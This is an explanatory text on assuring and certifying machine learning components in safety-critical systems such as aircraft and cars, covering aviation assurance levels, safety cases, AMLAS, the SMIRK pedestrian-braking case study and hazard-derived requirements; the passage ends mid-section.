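# Assuring and certifying machine learning components in safety-critical systems

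## What assurance has to show, and why learned components make it harder

Safety assurance is the work an organisation does to justify confidence that a system will not do unacceptable harm in use. Makers of aircraft, trains, medical devices and power plants have done it for decades, and regulators rely on it when deciding whether a product may enter service. Most established methods assume that people designed the system's behaviour and can explain it. A learned component does not fit that assumption. The term covers any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. Aviation documents call it a machine learning constituent.

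*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) is a small example, a certification case study of a neural network that reads airport signs. The network marks each sign in the image from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft and identifies its type. The team generated the images for the study with flight simulators. They specified three American airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres, and linked 552 images to those specifications. One of their networks reached an average precision (a score for correct detections) of 100 percent on its test images.

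That score alone would not justify relying on the network. Someone would also have to show that simulated images resemble what a real camera sees, and either that the three airports represent the others or that crews will use the system only at those three. They would also have to work out what happens when the network misreads a sign, and whether the crew or the rest of the aircraft can handle the error.

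### Who shows what to whom

Assurance is planned work that gives justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. Its results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A component can be well assured but uncertified if nobody has applied for certification.

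Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct from protected records what a system did, which version did it and who changed it. It matters most in shared systems such as air traffic control and power grids, where several organisations run components that act on the same operations and one organisation's mistake can affect all the others. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which covers the United States national airspace system, found that existing software assurance practices make no provision for learning from data.

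The developer builds and trains the component. The applicant, often the aircraft manufacturer, seeks approval for the whole product and must show that it complies. An assessor examines the evidence and may work for the regulator, for the applicant or independently of both. The regulator makes the rules and issues the finding on compliance. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The component itself carries no responsibility. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats it as a tool and holds its designer accountable.

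Regulators can write prescriptive or goal-setting rules. A prescriptive rule specifies the process, such as which documents to write and which tests to run. An assessor can easily check compliance, but the rule suits only the technology its drafters knew. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the applicant to argue that the design achieves it. Such rules still apply when the technology changes, but they depend more on the argument and on the assessor's judgement.

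Aviation mixes the two. The American rule on systems in large aeroplanes sets goals, including that no single failure may be catastrophic. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that industry associations write detailed standards beneath the rule, which have no legal force of their own. A regulator can recognise such a standard as a means of compliance, a method it accepts for showing that a rule is met. The FAA's guidance to the American rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers "acceptable means, but not the only means". An applicant with a learned component may therefore propose another method, but has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

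Regulators differ on whether the goals themselves need rewriting. The FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to be adequate for components that stop learning before they enter service. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is based on the view that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning. The practical difference is modest, because the FAA also considers its detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for machine learning.

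### Severity, probability and assurance levels

The amount of evidence required depends on the consequences of a failure. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five severity classes and sets a permitted probability for each. This probability is an average per flight hour, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is predicted to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type by the total hours they will fly. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which indicates how rigorous development must be.

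| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
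| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less; no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million hours for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure.

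Nobody can confirm such a number by flying, because a thousand aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Applicants instead calculate the number from the failure rates of separate parts and the chance that several fail together. The FAA does not accept the calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Development assurance levels exist because mistakes in requirements or design have no failure rate that an engineer can look up. The FAA defines development assurance as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected such mistakes. The more severe the possible effect, the more of this work the developer must do.

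The required level depends on how a network is used, so the same network can need different levels in different uses. Dmitriev and colleagues considered three uses for their sign reader. It needs level D as an aid that displays signs to a pilot who is still looking out of the window. It needs level C if it warns the crew or triggers the brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. In an aircraft that taxis itself, it needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

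Learned components do not fit neatly into either half of this scheme. When a network misreads a sign, the cause is a flaw present since the end of training, not a part that has broken. The flaw appears whenever an image triggers it, so it looks like a design mistake. But over thousands of flights, such images occur at some rate, which an engineer can try to estimate. In an illustrative analysis of a runway detector, Durand and colleagues use both halves, assigning the detector level C and a permitted failure rate of one per ten thousand approaches.

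### How conventional software assurance works

For a simple device, engineers can test every state. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems and lets the applicant rely on a disciplined development process instead. For airborne software, that process follows the main standard, DO-178C.

The developer derives high-level software requirements, which state what the program must do, from the system requirements, then refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. If one requirement is that the brakes come on when the aircraft passes a holding position without clearance, an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that exercise those lines and the results. This set of links is called traceability. It has to work in both directions so that engineers can find requirements that have not been implemented and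 code that should not be there because no requirement calls for it.

Reviewers use test coverage to check how thorough the tests are. They first confirm that every requirement has tests, then measure how much of the code those tests execute. The least strict measure, statement coverage, counts the statements that ran. Decision coverage also records whether each branch went both ways, and the strictest measure requires evidence that every condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain a function that nobody asked for.

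### What training changes

The first difficulty is that data defines part of the intended behaviour. No requirement for the sign reader describes, pixel by pixel, what a holding position sign looks like in fog. Labelled images carry that information, so Dmitriev and colleagues treat the datasets themselves as high-level software requirements. A wrong label is then a wrong requirement, and an accidental regularity in the images, such as the way a simulator draws shadows, can become part of the specification without anyone choosing it. EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

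Traceability also fails, because what a network learns is stored in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. In a conventional controller, a number such as a maximum braking force comes from physics or from a requirement, and someone can explain it. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why a network's weights can't be explained this way. First, a network may have millions of weights, and different subsets of them matter for different inputs. Second, the weights are set by training, not derived from requirements. Third, the intermediate quantities that some networks compute have no meaning a reader could match to a requirement. The FAA describes the result as a broken link, because the trained network now is the lowest-level requirements, and the designer can neither derive them from the requirements above nor show that they cover those requirements.

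DO-178C allows for configuration files, but Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, rejected treating a network's weights as one. The developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. They judged this impossible for a large network, though it is practical for a short table of settings.

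Coverage is still measurable, but it stops being informative. A typical layer of a network computes

$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the weights and $b$ a list of added constants. The code for this is a loop of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so almost any image runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100 percent code coverage. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the program would no longer read signs, and its coverage score would stay the same.

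The difficulty depends on the level. At level D, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded in 2021 that a developer can meet all the remaining objectives. At level C, they do apply. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 additional objectives for the sign reader. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model instead of the final executable code. For the other five, including traceability and coverage, they relied on the system's architecture, which included a second, differently built network and a monitor that blocks the output when the two networks disagree. This architecture gives a reason to tolerate errors in either network, but it does not show what each has learned.

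Assurance is easier when someone has already specified the intended behavior in full. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used neural networks to compress the tables of simplified collision avoidance systems. Because the table gives the right advice for every listed situation, they could compare the network with each entry and store corrections wherever it was wrong. The same check isn't possible for photographs of signs, because nobody can list every possible photograph with its correct label.

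### Which errors, and which version

A claim about a learned component holds only within its operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it must work. If the sign reader misreads a sign at 12 metres in fog at Boston, it has failed inside its domain, and the developer's evidence about performance was too weak or too optimistic. If it misreads one at 40 metres, or at an airport outside the specification, that evidence may still be sound, and the fault lies with whatever allowed the system to operate there. Better training is a remedy for the first kind of failure, while the second calls for operating limits or a check that detects unfamiliar conditions.

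The boundary is only as clear as its description. The sign reader's data requirements cover airport, weather, time of day, distance, height and sideways offset, but not dirty lenses or damaged signs. An assessor therefore could not tell from the requirements which kind of error a misreading in those conditions would be. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls for separate domains for the whole system and the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) objects that developers have no further guidance on defining them.

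Assurance must also cover a particular version of a component. The FAA distinguishes learned components, whose weights stay fixed in service, from learning components, which keep changing. A typical fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. Its developer may collect data in service and train a successor, but each new version needs assurance before release. If a component keeps learning, the evidence describes a version that no longer exists, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic, and Durand and colleagues exclude learning in service because an unverified model would be making the decisions.

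The aviation industry formally set out the incompatibilities in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). This statement of concerns came from a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, which had begun work on a machine learning standard in 2019. The statement assessed whether existing software, hardware and system standards suit machine learning in airborne and ground equipment, and outlined what a new standard would need. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described that standard, AS6983, as forthcoming.

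Specialists disagree about what should fill the gap. EASA proposes learning assurance, which extends the older discipline to data, training and the trained model's performance, including generalisation (how well the model does on inputs it was not trained on). The agency also wants developers to open the "black box" as far as practicable. Durand and colleagues consider that unnecessary for certification and would judge the component by its measured performance, as engineers do with hardware. Their position is strongest where the permitted failure rate is relatively high. Tests can plausibly demonstrate a rate of one failure in ten thousand approaches, the figure for their runway detector, but come nowhere near demonstrating one in a billion. In its 2024 paper, EASA accordingly ruled out learned components at levels A and B for the time being.

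## Writing the safety case

A developer who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements needs another way to justify the network to people who did not build it. A safety case suits this purpose because a sceptical assessor can identify exactly which step of the argument to dispute.

British nuclear operators were among the first to write safety cases, as a condition of their licences. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, regulations introduced in 1992 required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters. Britain's railways came under a similar rule in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence also asks its suppliers for safety cases. Writing a safety case does not make a system safe, and serious accidents have followed poor ones.

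### How a case fits together

A safety case is built from claims. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that an assessor can judge true or false. Its examples range from "Unit testing is complete" to a claim that a system is adequately safe during shutdown.

For a large claim such as "the detector is safe", the author has to state the context (the version, the vehicle and the operating domain) and the assumptions, which the argument relies on but does not prove. One assumption might be that somebody else's hazard analysis is correct. An argument step then explains why several smaller claims together support the larger one. The author keeps dividing claims until a test report, a review record or a proof can support each one directly.

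Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents all this as a tree. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain argument steps, called strategies, and circles contain evidence, called solutions. Context goes in rounded boxes at the side, assumptions in ovals marked A, and justifications in ovals marked J. A solid arrowhead means "supported by", a hollow one means "in the context of", and a small diamond under a box marks an unfinished argument.

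Adelard's notation, CAE, has only three basic elements: claims, arguments and evidence. Authors write context and assumptions into the text of those elements. This makes the diagram simpler but an unstated assumption easier to overlook. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, a similar technique, as a simplified version of GSN. The notation matters less than which claims the author chooses. For example, one aviation approach bases the argument on intent, correctness and innocuity, and an author could draw that argument in either notation.

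The third version of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) made it easier to show doubt. It added a mark for links that need their own supporting argument and a way to draw a challenge next to the claim it disputes.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), proposes a set of claims for a learned component, which GSN itself does not supply. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, each with an argument pattern in the form of a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. The developer fills in the blanks from the documents, data and test results that the stage produces, which AMLAS calls artefacts.

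| Stage | Main inputs | Main artefacts produced | Top claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component; system and environment descriptions | Safety requirements for the model; results of validating them | The developed model satisfies the component's safety requirements |
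| 3. Data | Safety requirements for the model | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; generation log; validation results | The data is sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | Safety requirements for the model; development and internal test data | The model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; its safety requirements; verification data | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each safety requirement |
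| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions | Log of deployment assumptions; check of the platform; integration test plan and results | The deployed component satisfies its safety requirements |

The stages loop. If verification shows that the model fails in fog, the team may have to collect more data or reconsider a requirement.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car's stop-sign detector, with illustrative numbers, to show how one stage of the method feeds the next. Scoping begins with what the car needs and does not mention machine learning. Engineers might ask how many stop signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will pass and how many camera frames it will get of each. In the example, the resulting requirements are that the detector must find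 a stop sign in 95 percent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second stage turns these three limits into something a developer can measure on a model. The example combines them into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. The model must reach that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The single score is the weakest part of the example, because a model could exceed 0.90 and still break one of the three limits. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that one value rarely defines safe performance, and they expect the developer to show that the threshold guarantees the original requirements.

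For the data stage, the developers write requirements on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then assemble three separate datasets. They train on the first and run their own tests on the second. They have no access to the third until they consider the model ready for release. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. They also add synthetic images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain.

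During learning, the developers log why they chose the type of network, its settings and the final candidate from several that passed. Verification then uses the unseen data, which should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. In the example, the score drops below 0.90 once simulated fog passes a level of 0.5, so the claim holds only if the car will not meet thicker fog. In deployment, the model moves to the vehicle's own computer. The example car uses a lighter software library that stores weights less precisely, and the team has to repeat the verification tests on that hardware.

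Deployment is also the stage that changed most after 2021. The original version had three activities: integrate the model, test the integration and fill in the pattern. The 2025 version has four, beginning with a log of assumptions about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive. The developer checks the actual platform against this log. The pattern now includes a claim that someone will manage any violation of the assumptions throughout the component's life. These changes matter because deployment can reveal hazards that the designers did not identify. In a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis, these included correct classifications accompanied by an incompletely annotated map of the tissue, and the team had to reopen the hazard analysis behind stage one.

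Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a tool that recommends doses for sepsis patients. These uses show that people can follow the method, but not that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it. They designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, so the wider system needs its own safety case.

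### One branch, from top claim to test result

The fullest public example with measured results is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which they believe is the first by a team that did not invent the method.

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does. This check is meant to prevent ghost braking, which is braking hard for something that is not a person. The operating domain is limited to single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

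One branch of the argument runs as follows:

1. The pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements in the operating domain. The context is the description of the system, the domain and the component. The argument assumes that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements.
2. The developed model satisfies those requirements. (A separate branch covers deployment.)
3. The model identifies pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away.
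4. It meets the performance requirements, one of which says that it may miss no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
5. It meets that limit on the verification data.
6. The evidence is a test in which the component missed the pedestrian in 2,927 of 92,592 images, or 3.2 percent.

Claim 5 also needs supporting claims that the testers are independent, the test data are sufficient and the test platform represents the one used in operation. The independence claim is strong because engineers from a company that took no part in developing the model led the verification.

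The calculation in step 6 slightly understates the miss rate because Borg and colleagues divided the misses by all images, including those with no pedestrian. Their counts imply 87,012 images with a pedestrian, which raises the rate to 3.4 percent, still well under the limit. The limit is harder to defend. It corresponds to a requirement for 93 percent accuracy that the team took from an example in the 2021 AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues included only to illustrate what such a requirement looks like. Borg and colleagues say their tests confirmed that the figure suits SMIRK, but they do not derive it from an acceptable rate of collisions.

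### Two attacks on the branch

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

A rebutting defeater for claim 4 is that the component misses too many people whose clothes differ from those in the training images. The developers trained both networks on three adults in casual or business dress. The verification images show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the anomaly detector produced 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Each of these three people appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the component missed the worker in roughly 9 percent of them, which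 is over the limit. Borg and colleagues do not report this rate. They treated children as the most troublesome group and showed that the requirements hold for them. The design makes the problem worse because the system ignores an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, whatever later images show.

There is good reason to have an anomaly detector, but not to accept one that rejects construction workers. The detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, and without it the model exceeds its limit on false detections. The hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, while a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

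Another reply is that a single missed image hardly matters at ten images a second. The safety case therefore requires that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the component miss the pedestrian at most once. With the anomaly detector, it missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3 percent of sequences. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their results use a limit of 3 percent, but the requirement allows only 1 percent.

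Tests of the whole system offer some reassurance. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although it hit two pedestrians who started 15 and 20 metres away. Only four scenarios used the construction worker, which is too few to answer the question convincingly. That would require more varied clothing in the training data, a retrained anomaly detector and a new test with a pedestrian figure that neither network has seen.

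The undercutting defeater is that simulator results are a poor guide to real roads. The whole dataset contains eight human figures, every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and hardly anything in the background changes except the clouds. These limitations undermine the side claims that the test data are sufficient and the platform is representative, but they don't show that the 3.2 percent figure is wrong.

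The context of the safety case can answer this defeater, though more testing in the simulator could not. Borg and colleagues argue only that SMIRK is safe in the simulator, and they tell readers never to use it in a real vehicle. The simulator is therefore the operating environment, so the defeater fails. If someone put the component in a car, the defeater would succeed until they had collected evidence from real cameras and radars.

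### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this kind of attack a routine part of writing the case. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they report that conventional safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their method keeps the tree of claims and evidence but sets stricter rules for building it.

Authors must look for defeaters systematically and record them in the case along with the answers. They may even write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. The aim is to reduce confirmation bias, since people who have spent months arguing that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their view.

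The argument steps should also be deductive where possible. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the smaller claims are true, whereas an inductive step only makes the conclusion more likely. "The component passed on three figures, so it will recognise every pedestrian in the domain" is inductive. To make it deductive, the author has to add the claim that those three figures represent every pedestrian in the domain for detection. A reviewer will then ask whether they represent a construction worker, for example. The added claim is still uncertain, but it is now explicit and has to be supported with evidence.

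Some doubt will remain, and the method requires a recorded judgement about it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three options: defeat the defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt that comes with the decision to deploy. An obvious candidate for residual doubt in SMIRK is its weakness at detecting pedestrians who are entering or leaving the picture. The network alone missed the pedestrian in 165 of 1,031 such images, or 16 percent, and the anomaly detector raised this to 22 percent. Borg and colleagues list the weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour and call it expected. Assurance 2.0 would also require someone to decide whether the risk is acceptable and write down why, perhaps because a person walking towards the road will soon be fully in view.

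The method's weak point is its reliance on judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, and assumes for the exercise that the remaining doubt is minor. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is then to ignore the doubt when weighing the evidence. They do not say how much weight is enough, so practitioners have to set their own thresholds. A developer under pressure to ship could call a serious doubt minor, and the method's only protection is that the decision is recorded, so others can challenge it.

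### Can an argument have a confidence score?

The disagreement is about attaching a number to the argument itself, such as 95 percent confidence that the top claim is true, not about measured failure rates such as SMIRK's 3.2 percent. If such a number were trustworthy, a regulator could use it to compare cases and a developer could use it to see which evidence to strengthen next.

In most proposals, experts state how strongly they believe each piece of evidence, and their answers are then combined up the tree of claims. Some proposals use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from stated dependencies between claims. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an expert leave part of their belief uncommitted when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

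Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve of these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that supporters rarely tested their methods in experiments or against historical cases, and usually offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, they got implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

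Combining confidence in separate claims into a single score can be misleading. Suppose a case covers ten hazards, and experts are 99 percent confident that the developer has controlled nine of them but only 10 percent confident about the tenth. The average is 90 percent, even though one hazard is probably uncontrolled. Multiplying the ten figures gives about 9 percent, which exposes the problem. But multiplication treats the claims as independent, and it gives more detailed cases lower scores. An author who divides one safety claim into a hundred parts, each at 99 percent, gets 37 percent.

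Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is to check the logic first. If a step lacks a premise it needs, the case fails and no number can rescue it. Probabilities come in only once the argument is sound. If the premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ together guarantee the conclusion $C$, then

$$1 - \Pr(C) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - \Pr(P_i)\bigr).$$

The doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, whether or not the premises are independent. For the ten hazards the bound is 0.99, so the other nine do not mask the bad one. For the claim in a hundred parts the bound is 1, which is uninformative because doubt can never exceed 1. The approach therefore avoids the misleading average but often gives a bound too high to be useful.

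Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses logic software to check Assurance 2.0 cases, repeats this view. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. It predicts that developers will often work through the defeaters until none is a significant source of doubt, then simply describe their confidence as "adequate".

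For learned components, the sceptics of numerical confidence have the better argument at present. An expert who is 95 percent confident that "the test data are sufficient" has no record of similar judgements to check that figure against. "Adequate" is also vague, but an assessor can check it by examining the specific defeaters listed and the answers to them.

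## Deriving requirements for the component from system hazards

SMIRK's 93 percent accuracy requirement was taken from an example, so the component could meet it without anyone knowing how many collisions would result. Engineers avoid this problem by starting with the harm the whole system could cause and deriving a numerical requirement for the component from that. In aviation, this process starts with a functional hazard assessment.

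The assessment begins with a statement of what the system does and in what conditions, such as "Keeps the aircraft on the centreline from touchdown until it stops, on runways with painted markings, by day or night". From this, engineers can identify which errors matter and under which conditions they have to control them. A statement such as "Detects the runway" is too vague to analyse in this way.

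The engineers then list how each function can fail. At a minimum, they consider loss of the function and wrong results, with or without a warning. Wrong results without a warning are often more dangerous than a loss, because a pilot can take over after seeing the guidance disappear but has no reason to when trusting a false position.

Engineers grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers in each phase of flight, because losing steering guidance is harmless at the gate but may be fatal at landing speed. The grade determines the design assurance level and the permitted probability of the failure. The engineers then allocate that probability among operating conditions and parts of the system.

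Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate allocation with an aircraft that taxis itself using a camera and a neural network. They assume a limit of one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations. If $w_i$ is the share of operations that take place in condition $i$, $r_i$ the excursion rate permitted there and $T$ the overall limit, the allocation has to satisfy

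$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i \le T.$$

Denney and Pai suppose that 10 percent of operations are at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, and they set the limit for those at one excursion in 100,000 operations. That limit is too high, because 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, so the other 90 percent would get none of the total allowance of one excursion per million operations. A limit of five per million in those conditions would leave about 0.56 per million for all other conditions.

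The network's limit can be looser than the excursion limit because a wrong estimate causes an excursion only if it is large enough, lasts long enough and gets past the monitors, backups and emergency braking.

### Why average accuracy is not a safety requirement

In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) derive requirements for the network in a similar system from the hazard of leaving the runway. To stay on the runway, the aircraft must follow the centreline to within a set distance, so the network must estimate its distance from the centreline accurately. They also want estimates that don't drift from one image to the next or change much when an input is abnormal. A broken sensor should give no output or an explicit error.

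An average error can hide a short run of large errors. Suppose a network's distance estimates are wrong by 0.5 metres on average over 1,000 images. The network may be wrong by 0.5 metres every time, which is probably harmless, or it may be exactly right in 980 images and wrong by 25 metres in 20 consecutive ones, which could steer the aircraft onto the grass. The average also depends on the mix of test images, so a developer can lower it by adding easy ones.

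A usable requirement specifies the error, the conditions and the tolerable rate. With invented numbers, it might read: "In no more than one in 100,000 landings at night on a wet runway shall the estimated distance from the centreline be wrong by more than 2 metres for longer than one second without a warning." The 2 metres would come from the width of the runway and the landing gear, the one second from how fast the aircraft can drift, and the rate from the allocation. The rate is per landing rather than per image because successive images look alike, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next.

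Without an accuracy requirement, engineers can't judge whether a component is good enough, however carefully they measure it. Asaadi and colleagues had no such requirement for their network, so they could describe the spread of its errors but not decide whether the network was acceptable.

### A camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway

The fullest recent example in aviation is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), in which engineers at GE analyse a hypothetical system. They treat the system as design assurance level A for research purposes, although EASA has so far ruled out learned components at that level. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

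The system is meant for emergencies such as pilot incapacitation, and for giving pilots extra help. After touchdown, it lines up the aircraft's nose with the runway centreline while the aircraft slows to a stop. Only one of the two versions has a person who can override the autopilot.

Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate perception subsystem. Each subsystem has an input filter, which should block images unlike the training data, and a trained neural network. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft and the runway. The flight management system receives all three pairs of estimates, decides on a correction and sends commands to the autopilot.

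The data cover much less than this design does. They come from a public Stanford dataset, recorded in a flight simulator with one aircraft model, a Cessna 208B, on one runway at Grant County International Airport. The only camera, on the right wing, took one image per second in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies, which gave 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. The network's original developers wanted a model small enough for formal analysis, so they cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels.

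They trained one network on each condition and a fifth on all four together. Paul and colleagues use the fifth. Its errors on the test images were as follows, with lower scores being better:

| Test condition | Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on this condition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 6,588 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 6,595 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 6,561 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
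| Night | 6,652 | 15.7 | 21.6 |

The combined network's average over the whole test set is 6.4, which is far above its daytime score and far below its night score. The score also combines the squared error in distance with the squared error in angle. If it is a plain sum in metres and degrees, a score of 15.7 could mean a typical position error of 4 metres with a perfect heading, or a heading error of 4 degrees with a perfect position. Engineers therefore can't tell from the score how close the aircraft would come to the edge.

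### From the failure table to the requirements

The hazard assessment covers three levels, and Paul and colleagues grade every failure in it as catastrophic.

| Level | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of sideways steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect sideways steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Perception subsystems | All three stop giving correction data | The flight management system may be unable to work out the aircraft's alignment |
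| Perception subsystems | Their combined data are dangerously misleading | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Neural network | Noise, tilt or stretching that the training data did not include | The network gives a wrong correction |
| Neural network | Inputs change over time, for example after a sensor update | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no output |

The table includes both breakdowns and ordinary network behaviour. Even a well-trained network will sometimes give a wrong answer for a normal image it has not seen before. Paul and colleagues accept that this is not necessarily a failure of the network, but they count any behaviour that can lead to a failure higher up in the system as a failure condition. This rule is sensible because the aircraft leaves the runway whether or not the wrong answer counts as a network failure.

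From these failures and the system's intended function, they write four requirements:

1. The perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing.
2. The network must do the same whenever it receives a filtered image.
3. The training data must include altered images that cover all known, non-malicious variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions.
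4. The flight management system must announce a failure when the corrections from all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

None of the four requirements sets a tolerable error or rate, so a tester could not fail the network for poor performance at night. The first two cover the angle but not the distance from the centreline, though the network computes both and an excursion depends directly on distance. They also apply to the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, but the images show it moving along the runway. Paul and colleagues call the third requirement notional and leave its quality out of scope. Their hierarchy shows how a hazard leads to requirements on both the network and the equipment that uses its output, but a real project would need to add numerical limits.

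### Arguing from three properties

The safety argument rests on the Overarching Properties, which grew out of an FAA workshop in 2015. The intention was to replace long lists of process objectives with a few properties that justify approval. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three:

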